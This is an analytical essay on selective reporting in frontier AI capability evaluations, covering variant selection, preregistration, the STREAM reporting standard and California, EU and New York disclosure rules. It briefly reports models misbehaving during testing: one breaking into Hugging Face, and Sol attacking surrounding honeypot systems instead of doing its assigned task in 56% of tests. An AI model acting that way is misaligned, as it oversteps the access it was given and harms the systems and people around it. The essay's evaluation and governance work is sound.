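Evidence from inside a company could show whether omissions lean one way. David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes him as the writer of the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches, so he probably knew more than almost anyone about what went into them. Robinson gave his reasons for leaving in an essay in The Atlantic, quoted in part in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that as OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next", it was failing to take the care he thought necessary. He told Scott Simon of NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken'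 tech culture*).

A spokesperson for OpenAI replied that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. The spokesperson also said the company was making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage.

Robinson's account is good evidence of haste, because he was well placed to see it. Haste usually leads to weaker elicitation and less complete reports, and both tend to understate what a model can do. But his published criticisms are about the company's speed, its reliance on trial and error, and its failure to stop its own AI from going rogue during testing. In the passages Constantin quotes, he doesn't accuse OpenAI of hiding results or choosing tests to get a low rating. OpenAI doesn't address reporting in its reply. The resignation therefore makes rushed testing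 a more likely explanation for the gaps, but provides little evidence about deliberate selection.

Other critics suspect intent. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) headed one part of his review "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Autonomy Threat Model 2 is one of the ways Anthropic thinks an AI acting on its own could cause harm. A close reader can show that an argument is bad, but would need internal messages, drafts or testimony to show that the company knew it was bad.

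### High ratings as counterevidence

Developers announce high ratings fairly often, which is evidence that they do not always lean towards low ones. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, although it doubted two of the three tests that the model had passed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold. In the card for its 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

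A high rating costs little when the safeguards already exist, so it is stronger evidence against a bias when it imposes new costs.

By that measure, OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity is the best counterexample. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. The company delayed its release and held back some larger training runs for future versions until it had stricter security rules for them. It restarted a large one on 28 August. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI could have argued for a lower rating, because its definition refers to "many" hardened systems and Astra had failed the hardest challenges set by an outside tester.

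Most of the published evidence for the rating comes from OpenAI, but outsiders can check some of it. OpenAI said it was telling the maintainers about the two previously unknown flaws that Astra had found and used on the newer version of ExploitBench. The maintainers can tell whether the flaws are real, so OpenAI would have had trouble inventing them to advertise the model's skill.

The Critical rating for hacking is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI always rates its models below thresholds that would burden the company. The rating is still compatible with a bias in areas where the evidence is easier to dispute. A working attack on a current browser is hard to explain away, but in biology and self-improvement OpenAI has to infer the danger from substitute tasks, which leaves more room for an interpretation that suits the company. OpenAI also reached the Critical rating weeks after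 another of its models had broken into Hugging Face, when an optimistic verdict on hacking would have been hard to defend.

OpenAI also released Astra soon after rating it Critical, because it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. Once a developer has admitted that a model is dangerous, the release depends on the evidence about safeguards, and the same questions about selection apply to that evidence. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The model itself therefore let through about one request in twelve, and OpenAI relies on other layers of protection to catch those.

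It also used honeypots to test whether the models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. A result of zero is hard to interpret without the number of trials. Zero attempts in 100 trials would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 20 trials with a rate of up to about 14%.

Neither company's record on releases is one-sided. Constantin reported that OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in the week that Robinson resigned, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. The cancellation is evidence that OpenAI would not report whatever it took to release a model. It doesn't show how OpenAI treats a borderline score on a capability test, where the decision is less visible and there may be a respectable argument for a lower rating.

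### Why harsh reviews could lead to shorter cards

Developers can reasonably object that reviews like Simula's penalize disclosure. The reviewers found the sevenfold increase in Mythos 5's card because Anthropic had printed it. If the company had left it out, the reviewers would have had one fewer serious criticism. If critics search the longest cards for embarrassing details but don't criticize a company that publishes only four pages, developers' lawyers will advise them to publish less.

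In 2025, critics of Claude Opus 4 had 36 pages on dangerous capabilities to examine, while critics of Grok 3 had no model card. A simple count of faults would therefore rank xAI above Anthropic. Simula partly avoided this problem by comparing Anthropic with its competitors and noting where Anthropic had disclosed more.

The objection doesn't excuse a misleading summary, because Anthropic could have put the regressions in the headline without adding a page to the card. Length can also make information hard to find. The one paragraph about Fable 5's hidden safeguard was in a 319-page card, and few customers will have read that far.

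Developers have an incentive to report a regression only if reviewers penalise them more for omitting an important result. A reviewer could therefore assume that an unreported test had the worst plausible outcome until the developer says otherwise. That would be unfair where secrecy protects the public, for example if a detailed result would point attackers to a particular method. The developer can then still name the capability area, say that it has withheld a result and state whether the result counted for or against the verdict.

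## Fixing the plan before the results are seen: preregistration

Suppose a model would get 85% of questions right if a developer could ask it an unlimited number of them. The developer gives it a test of 60 questions and treats a score of 80% as a warning sign, as OpenAI does on its tacit-knowledge test. The model ought to reach that bar, but it needs 48 correct answers and could be unlucky. The chance that it gets 47 or fewer is

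$$\sum_{i=0}^{47} \binom{60}{i}\, 0.85^{\,i}\; 0.15^{\,60-i} \approx 10.6\%$$

Now suppose the developer tests five variants of the model, all with the same true score, and reports only the lowest result. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one falls below the bar is

$$1 - (1 - 0.106)^5 \approx 43\%$$

The developer could publish a genuine score each time and still miss the danger four times as often.

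The effect is smaller for real variants, because they answer the same 60 questions and share most of their training. They tend to know the same answers, so a set of questions that happens to be hard for one is usually hard for all. The chance would stay at 10.6% if the five variants gave identical answers, and would be about 31% if their scores had a correlation of 0.5.

Counting the highest score instead protects against false rule-outs but causes more false alarms. The table compares the 85% model with one whose true score is 75%, again assuming independent results.

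| Score that counts | Chance that the 85% model falls below the bar | Chance that the 75% model reaches the bar |
|---|---|---|
| One variant, chosen in advance | 10.6% | 23% |
| The lowest of five | 43% | 0.07% |
| The highest of five | 0.001% | 73% |

In preregistration, the developer records its tests, scoring and decision rule in a dated document before it knows which choices would favor it. Readers can later compare the document with what the developer did.

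### Choosing among variants on Chatbot Arena

Selection among variants is well documented on Chatbot Arena, a product ranking where companies want high scores. People compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models. Companies could see the scores of all their variants and didn't have to publish the scores of those they rejected, so selection pushed the published scores up.

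Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking. To measure the effect, they entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena, the company that runs the ranking, replied that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It also objected that the large gain from private testing in the researchers' simulation depended on how much variation they had assumed. Their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

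Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes luck from real differences between variants. A company that finds and releases its best variant deserves the higher score. Only the part of the increase due to luck is bias, and new votes remove it.

This defence is reasonable for a product ranking but not for a rule-out. Chance affects the result of a 60-question test far more than that of 3,000 votes, and the developer usually stops collecting answers once it has published the card. A rule-out also has to count the strongest variant.

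Arena has since tightened its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a score from private testing stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. A company that launches a model through an early release on the site must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Once a test of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score. Capability tests could adopt all of these rules. But Arena still lets companies try several private variants and withdraw them, although Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every result.

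### What changed when medicine registered its trials

A trial of a heart drug can measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and the thickness of artery walls. If the researchers choose the primary outcome after seeing the data, they can pick one on which the drug happened to do well. Registration prevents this by making them name that outcome in a public registry beforehand. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, and many major journals began to require registration shortly after 2001.

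*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

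In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant positive effect on some heart-related measure other than the main one. Without registration, the researchers could have called that measure the main one, and almost half of the trials might have looked like successes, not far from the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin looked for other explanations for the drop in positive results. Placebo comparisons were about as common in the later trials (64%) as in the earlier ones (60%), so tougher comparisons don't explain it. Industry funding was common in the later trials, but it would be expected to produce more positive results, not fewer. Still, they did not claim that registration caused the drop. Their sample was small and came from a single funder. Around 2000, ordinary heart care also improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the funder became more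 involved in running the trials.

The later success rate of 8% may also be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review of 120 very large trials, found that 33 (28%) had a significant primary result in favour of the treatment. Registration probably explains part of the drop from 57%, but there is no good reason to expect an effect that large elsewhere.

### When the developer wants the test to fail

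In a rule-out, a developer wants to show that its model is below a threshold, so it can benefit from a sloppy test. This differs from a drug trial, where sloppiness hurts a company trying to show that its drug works, because noise hides the benefit. A developer could register weak prompts and a poor harness in advance, follow the plan exactly and wrongly conclude that its model is below the threshold.

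The closer comparison is with a noninferiority trial, and a rule-out should work the same way. Such a trial aims to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. The researchers state beforehand how much worse would be too much. They succeed only if the data rule out a difference that large, so a small or noisy trial fails.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a strict rule for a different purpose, checking whether an AI research agent has made a real improvement. The evaluator compares the agent's result $A$ with a baseline $b$, and accepts the improvement only if the lower end of the confidence interval reaches a gain fixed in advance:

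$$\text{LCB}\left[\mu(A) - \mu(b)\right] \;\geq\; \delta_{\min}$$

For a rule-out, the developer can turn the rule round and require the upper end of the interval for the model's true score $\mu$ to be below the bar $T$:

$$\text{UCB}\left[\mu\right] \;<\; T$$

On the 60-question test with a bar of 80%, a developer that wants 95% confidence could conclude that the model is below the bar only if the model answered 42 or fewer questions correctly (70%). This requirement lowers the chance of wrongly clearing the 85% model from 10.6% to about 0.2%. A developer that reported the lowest of five independent results would wrongly clear it about 1% of the time, instead of 43%.

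The drawback is that harmless models become harder to clear. The developer could rule out the model with a true score of 75% only about 22% of the time. A longer test helps because it narrows the interval. With 240 questions, the highest score that allows a rule-out rises from 70% to about 75%. The developer therefore has a reason to run a better test, which it would lack if any score below the bar were enough.

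*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* also counts every audit that the evaluator starts against a fixed allowance for error, even if the evaluator never finishes it. Without such a rule, a developer could stop a run that was going badly, blame a technical fault and start again.

### Proposals for AI evaluations

The simplest proposal is to turn each capability threshold into a test score before testing begins. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a 2024 post, recommends this along with a safety buffer in case the developer fails to draw out the model's full ability. When nobody can say which score would be dangerous, the post suggests that the developer name a lower score that would make it reassess the risk and a higher one at which it would accept that the model had reached the threshold.

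The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, also from 2024, describes a similar long-term goal, which is to match each threshold to a set of tests and "clearly define in advance which evaluation results we would consider above the threshold". *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that experts should agree on thresholds while designing an evaluation, not debate them once it is under way. The AI Security Institute has since reported that members of an international network of government institutes agree that evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before developing or running a test. This is a much weaker commitment, because a stated purpose leaves the score, the checkpoint and the scoring rule open.

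A bar fixed in advance is of little use if the test measures the wrong thing. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, proposed that regulators should make developers publish the assumptions behind their tests, defend them and submit the defence to outside experts. For a model that already exists, they list three:

- the developer has considered all the relevant ways in which the model could cause harm;
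- a model that fails the substitute task could not do the dangerous one;
- the testers have drawn out enough of the model's ability.

Barnett and Thiergart add seven more assumptions for predictions about future models, such as that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to notice them. They think development of a high-risk system should stop if the developer can't justify its assumptions. That is a severe penalty, especially since they also argue that nobody can currently justify some of the assumptions about AI acting on its own. But the list would be useful even without the penalty. On OpenAI's SHP2 protein test, for example, the developer would have to explain why a model that predicts those measurements poorly could not design a pathogen in some other way.

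Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, developers should state which results would have changed their conclusion. They get full credit only if they also report whether they had registered this interpretation beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. OpenAI could have met the minimum for its self-improvement test on 41 research bugs by publishing the score that would have changed its conclusion.

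*Evaluation Cards* (2026) applies the idea earlier, while someone is still building the test. It asks whether the builders filed a public or time-stamped plan with rules for including and excluding tasks. Such a plan would help with sets like the 42 long software tasks that Anthropic used in 2025, where readers had to trust the company's account of which tasks were valid.

The most detailed proposal is a six-phase protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*. Evaluators file the plan after the third phase, before they collect any data. They can file it publicly or share it only with a review board or another trusted party. At the end, they publish a report that explains every departure from the plan. For evaluations that continue during training, Carro and colleagues suggest deciding at the start which tests to use for tracking progress and which to save for the final model.

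They criticise recent system cards for giving little information about why the developer chose its tests and whether it ran others it didn't report. But their protocol has had no real trial on a threshold disclosure. Five of their six worked examples apply it retrospectively to existing studies, and the sixth is hypothetical. They also think the protocol is most useful for small and medium-sized teams without established methods, which does not describe OpenAI or Anthropic.

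### What developers do now

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have registered a full plan for a threshold disclosure before running the tests. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), xAI's framework was then the only one to name the benchmarks it would use for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not decided which scores would trigger a particular response. Anthropic still writes that it can't give highly specific detail in advance.

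Developers fix some criteria beforehand, such as the 30% jump in biochemistry scores that would have led OpenAI to investigate GPT-5.5 further. Companies may also have internal plans that outsiders can't see. But readers can't tell whether OpenAI set the cutoffs for Astra's new biology tests before it saw any scores.

Government testers may be further ahead. Carro and colleagues report that the UK institute uses preregistration and considers it a way to speed up its work without losing quality. This helps answer the complaint that planning takes time, because a team that has already agreed on its scoring rules doesn't need to argue about them in the last week before a release.

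### Preregistered studies of language models

Researchers outside the large developers have already preregistered tests of commercial models. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of how often models leave out important medical information, filed its plan in a public repository before the main data collection. It later printed a table comparing the registered analysis of each of its eight hypotheses with the analysis actually run.

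One change resembles the problem of scoring refusals. GPT-5.2 sometimes returned an empty answer. The registered plan excluded such answers, but the authors scored each one 4 for harm by omission. They also reported the result under the original rule, under which five of the six models met the registered criterion and GPT-5.2 did not ($p = 0.08$). The authors may well have been right to change the rule, since an empty reply can harm a patient who needs advice. Because they had registered the original rule, readers can see that the change affected the result for GPT-5.2.

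*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) is stricter. For each invented world, the researchers put their predictions, pass marks, exact prompts and scoring programs in one file and locked it before the experiment. Their software stopped if the answering model's name differed from the one in the plan. If they found a mistake in a pass mark after the experiment, they left the file unchanged. This prevents a developer from quietly correcting a pass mark, but it also leaves known mistakes in the official record, with any explanation in a later document.

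*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) registered a study of AI judges that needed 129,770 requests. It lists each change to the plan with its date and how far the experiment had got by then. Knowing the stage helps readers distinguish harmless changes made before the first result from more worrying ones made after the last. However, the paper discloses that the dated plan was kept in the authors' own version-control system, not an outside registry. If a developer did the same, readers would have to trust the developer's own record of the dates.

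### A one-page plan for one threshold

The plan below is for an imaginary developer that wants to know whether a small, cheap model has reached OpenAI's High threshold in biology. It uses two of OpenAI's tests and their existing bars. A real plan would probably include more tests but would still fit on a page.

| Part of the plan | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the model give people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological threat? |
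| Tests and items | Tacit knowledge: 60 questions, bar 80%. Virology troubleshooting: 322 questions, bar 31%. An outside group keeps the numbered list of questions. Experts may remove a faulty question only if they haven't seen the model's answer, and we will publish the score with and without it. |
| Checkpoints | We will test the release candidate and a helpful-only version. The higher score on each test counts. Every run we start will appear in the report. |
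| Elicitation budget | Three people will spend ten working days improving the prompts and tools on separate practice questions. We will use the strongest computing mode that we plan to sell. If the practice score rises by more than two points in the last two days, we will add five days. If it is still rising after that, we will not rule the threshold out. |
| Attempts | Four per question. The score is the average over all attempts. |
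| Refusals | If the release candidate refuses a question, we will use the helpful-only version's answer. If both refuse, we will count the answer as correct. |
| Combination rule | We will rule the threshold out only if the model scores 70% or less on tacit knowledge and 26% or less on virology. If it reaches either bar, we will treat the threshold as reached. For any other result, we will report that we cannot rule it out and apply the same safeguards. |
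| Expert judgment | Our experts may raise the verdict for any reason they publish. They may not lower it under this plan. |
| Retest trigger | We will repeat both tests after any change to the weights, the tools or the computing mode, after any new method that adds three points on the practice questions, and after six months in any case. |
| Deviations | We will log the date of each change, the reason, the results that staff had already seen, and the score under the old rule and the new one. |
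| Filing | We will give the plan to a government institute before the first run, and publish it with the system card. |

The rule-out scores of 70% and 26% are the highest scores (rounded down) that would give 95% confidence that the true score is below the bar. They also create a middle zone where the developer must apply the safeguards even though the model hasn't reached a bar. GPT-6 Sol's tacit-knowledge score of 79.2% would fall in this zone, so the safeguards would no longer depend on how OpenAI had counted a single refusal.

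A model with a true score of 65% on tacit knowledge would miss the rule-out by chance about one time in six. If the developer considered that risk too high, it could write more questions, accept less confidence or argue for a higher bar, but it would have to do so before seeing the score.

Some of the numbers in the plan, such as the ten working days and the six months, are arbitrary. The bars are also open to the objections that apply to any bar set at a percentile of experts. Registering the plan makes these choices visible and keeps them fixed, but they may still be poor choices.

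The plan for a trial with volunteers would need a few more entries. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends piloting the whole procedure on people who won't take part in the main study and checking the grading rules against expert judgment. Researchers should also check whether changes to the AI system during the trial affected the results, and separate the analyses they planned from those they thought of later.

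### Models and tests that change quickly

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) treats frequent model releases as an advantage for preregistration, though developers could object that a plan written in spring will be out of date by summer. The paper addresses the concern that researchers will try one language model and setting after another until they get the result they want. The team tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models, chose a method and registered it on 25 March 2026.

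The authors filed the plan before the models it covered existed, so they could not have seen the results first. The plan named four companies and described which of their future releases would qualify, leaving out small and special-purpose versions. The first model to qualify provided the main test, and the authors treated five later ones as exploratory.

A developer could do nearly the same by filing its plan before the final training run starts. It only needs to know how it will choose the checkpoint and what it will do with the score, not what the model will be like. If a new tool or elicitation method appears in the meantime, the developer can add it and log the change. A change that can only raise the score does little to weaken a rule-out, so the plan could allow it without special permission.

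The plan should include a rule for saturated tests. If a model reaches the bar on a test, that result should count as a warning sign for that model, even if the developer suspects that the test has become too easy. The developer can retire the test for the next model, but it should register the replacement before that model's results arrive and run both tests once, as OpenAI did in biology.

A fixed plan also leaves experts free to run open-ended trials, like those in which Astra attacked a browser and an operating system. Under the plan above, the developer would report such trials as exploratory and could use them to raise the verdict. If the developer found something reassuring, it would include a proper test of that finding in the next plan. The main drawback is delay when the reassuring evidence is right.

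### Keeping the plan secret without being able to change it

Some plans contain information that would help an attacker, such as which step in making a weapon the developer considers hardest. The developer can still commit to such a plan by publishing its hash, a short string that a standard program calculates from the file. Changing a single character in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. When the developer later shows the file to a regulator, the regulator recalculates the hash and checks that it matches the published one. The physics and AI-judge studies both used SHA-256, a common hash function.

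Hashes have three weaknesses that a developer could exploit or overlook:

- A developer could file ten sealed plans with different bars and open only the one that suits the result. It should therefore number its plans in a public list and eventually account for every one, at least to a regulator.
- Outsiders can guess a very short secret. If the sealed file contained only a bar between 1% and 100%, anyone could calculate all 100 hashes and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the file prevents this.
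- A hash proves that the file existed on a certain date, but not that the developer hadn't already run the tests.

The last weakness is the most serious, because a developer can run its own model at any time, including before it files its plan. Carro and colleagues suggest letting outsiders comment on the plan or insist on small changes, since a team that has secretly finished its tests can't easily adjust them. An outside group could also withhold the test questions until the plan is filed. Neither method is perfect, but both make cheating harder and would require more people to keep it secret.

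### Training to a known test

If everyone knows which tests count, developers may train their models on them, either deliberately or because the questions have spread across the internet. On a capability test, this would usually inflate the score and cause a false alarm, so a developer that wanted to rule out a capability would have no reason to do it on purpose. The greater danger is that the developer trains the model to refuse those questions. The plan's requirement to test a helpful-only version is meant to catch this.

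A developer can publish the kind of test, the number of questions and the threshold score without publishing the questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US standards agency programme that tests models on data they could not have seen. The programme will begin with models that process images and text, so it doesn't yet cover the thresholds discussed here. The same arrangement could work for tests of biology or hacking.

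Testers can also fit their methods too closely to a test. If they improve their prompts on the questions they later use for the score, they will overestimate the model. The UK institute avoids this by using separate tasks for elicitation and testing, and the practice questions in the plan serve the same purpose. An overestimate would be a cautious error when the aim is to rule out a capability, but it would make the score harder to compare with the expert scores on which the bar is based.

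## What reporting standards and laws require developers to publish

If a developer has preregistered its bar, readers can see when it moves the bar after learning the score. A reporting standard lists the details a report must contain, but the developer still chooses the tests, the checkpoint and the bar, and can still move the bar. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for example, gives a developer full credit for its bar only if the developer says whether it set the bar before or after running the test. A developer that answers "after" can still get full credit, but readers then know to give the bar less weight.

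### How STREAM scores a report

Eight researchers, most of them at METR, SecureBio, GovAI or Stanford, published STREAM in August 2025. They had consulted 23 experts from governments, nonprofits, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, each with a minimum requirement and further details for full credit. Several of them limit the choices that can distort a threshold disclosure:

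| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | How many the model answered | If the developer used part of a longer test, the full length and how it picked the part |
| Scoring | The format of the answers | Any change to the scoring that the test's designers recommend, with a reason |
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, and whether any was identical to the release | If it didn't test the release, an estimate of the difference in ability |
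| Safeguards | Which were active, and whether testers tried to get around them | How hard the testers tried |
| Elicitation | The prompts, sampling method, tools and harness | The limits on time and tokens, and how the testers designed the prompts |
| Uncertainty | A margin of error | The number of runs |
| Human comparison | How many people took the test, their qualifications and their scores | How the developer recruited them, and the margin of error |
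| Time for review | A statement of how long staff had to consider the results before release | A rough figure |

A grader gives one point for full credit, half a point for the minimum and nothing for less. If $n$ criteria apply to a test, and the report fully meets $s$ of them and partly meets $p$, the share of available points is

$$\frac{s + \tfrac{1}{2}p}{n}$$

According to STREAM, a report has to meet every criterion in full before outsiders can properly scrutinise it. The information must also appear in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores printed only in the paper that introduced the test. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement about it.

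The score covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer can get full marks for a badly designed test by describing it properly. Developers can also meet some criteria without telling readers much. For example, when they estimate how the tested version differs from the released one, a short description in words is enough. OpenAI's caution that o1's exact figures "might vary slightly" could have counted, although the released model appears to have been clearly better than the tested one.

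A bigger gap is that developers lose no points for leaving out a test, because graders score only the tests that appear in the report. A developer could even raise its average score by omitting the test it documented worst. The closest safeguard is a criterion that gives full credit for a verdict only if the developer describes any other important evidence behind it, but graders can't tell when that description is incomplete.

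The first version of STREAM covers only question sets and similar tests in biology and chemistry, though it includes some preliminary advice on trials with volunteers. It describes extending the standard to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as probably fairly simple. OpenAI's recent system cards most need the standard for self-improvement, because the company gave no threshold for its test on 41 research bugs and no scores for the tests it had dropped.

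### Published scores for three companies

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, three of STREAM's designers, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), used it to grade the spring 2025 reports from OpenAI on o3, Anthropic on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of them graded most tests independently, and all three then settled the disagreements together. They sent their grades to the companies for comment.

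The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, which gives it a score between 5.5 and 11 out of 20, or 28% to 55%. Another of OpenAI's tests met 8 of 22. No test in the Claude report met more than 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19.

Reed and colleagues also recorded the best grade any of the three companies achieved on each criterion. The best grade was fully met on 8 of the 23 criteria and partly met on 8 more. A report that matched the best grade on every criterion would therefore have scored 12 out of 23, or 52%. No company included an example question, described its elicitation in full, or said concretely what results would have changed its conclusion.

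One of their examples shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test, which suggested that the new model was no better. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio ran its harder version, in which the model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but readers could not know that the improvement might not show up in the easier format. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it. OpenAI was using the harder format by the time it tested GPT-6 Astra.

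Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and perhaps level on the rest, though the virology comparison favors Gemini because the experts took the harder version of that test. Google's own chart showed steady progress but not that the model had caught up with experts.

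These grades are more than a year old, and all three companies had published their reports before STREAM existed. Reporting has since improved in some respects. For example, OpenAI's Astra card gives both raw and refusal-adjusted scores for its High-level biology tests. Reed and colleagues also chose companies that already published an unusual amount, so the industry as a whole would probably have scored lower.

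### California's SB 53

STREAM is voluntary, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been legally binding since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), and puts extra duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law does not cover models trained with less computing, however capable they are.

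*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it defines and assesses its own capability thresholds. The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information counts as a transparency report.

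The law requires only summaries. It doesn't specify which tests companies must run, and it doesn't require them to publish scores, cutoff scores, refusal counts or the name of the checkpoint. It encourages companies to match the industry's best practice in these reports but says they don't have to. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill called this a "very light-touch approach".

Each company also sets out in its framework how it decides what counts as a substantial modification, so whether OpenAI must report separately on a Pro mode depends largely on OpenAI's own criteria. A case at Google shows how much discretion companies have in such judgments. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a February 2026 update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google promises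 in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project, the watchdog group for which Gallagher was writing, asked about them, Google first said that its tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied. It later said that it had run additional tests, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card, and Gallagher inferred that the new Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

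The main protection against selective reporting is a ban on false or misleading statements. Developers may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they have followed their frameworks. Suppose a model reaches the bar on five of a company's nine tests, but the company describes only the other four and writes that the model scored below the bar "on our tests." That statement would probably be misleading. If the company instead wrote that the model scored below the bar on four named tests, the statement would be true, and a court would have to decide whether omitting the other five made it misleading. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, but a developer could also use it to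 defend a questionable choice of tests as reasonable expert judgment.

Developers can redact a report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years. But leaving a test out of the summary probably doesn't count as a redaction, so the developer wouldn't have to explain the omission.

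Models that a company uses only internally get less public reporting. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months. The section doesn't require the company to publish that summary.

### The EU's Model Report

The EU's rules require much more detail, but most of it goes to the regulator. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs its safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time it puts the model on the European market. The developer must describe the versions of the model, the results of the relevant evaluations, and how it ran and scored them and elicited the model's capabilities. It must also explain why it considers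 the risk acceptable and under what conditions that argument would no longer hold.

The developer also has to include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This is a useful check on weak elicitation. If a faulty tool had spoiled 30% of the attempts, the chance that at least one of five random samples would show the fault is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

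A fault that affected only 5% of attempts would have about a 23% chance of appearing in the samples, so the regulator would need more samples to find it.

The Code requires a company to publish a summarised version of its framework and Model Report only as far as this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and the company may remove sensitive material. The public may therefore see very little of either document, and outside researchers can't rely on getting the samples or detailed scores.

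The EU is stricter than California about updates. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has to consider at least every six months whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if a new integration increases the risk. The second condition could cover a product like dots, OpenAI's personal agents. A revised report must include a change log.

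Companies still choose their own evaluations and decide what levels of risk are acceptable. But the AI Office can ask for more information, including what other evaluations a company ran, and the Commission can fine the company for a misleading answer. Readers of a public system card can't compel a company to disclose those other evaluations.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, as in California. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Lawmakers replaced much of the text with California's wording but kept several of their own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE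 Act)*.

The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation will cost a company at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

Because so much of its wording comes from California's, New York's law probably leaves open most of the same choices about tests, checkpoints and thresholds. But the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If that power extends to the contents of reports, the department could settle some of these choices without another bill, for example by defining a substantial modification or requiring companies to name the checkpoint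 they tested.

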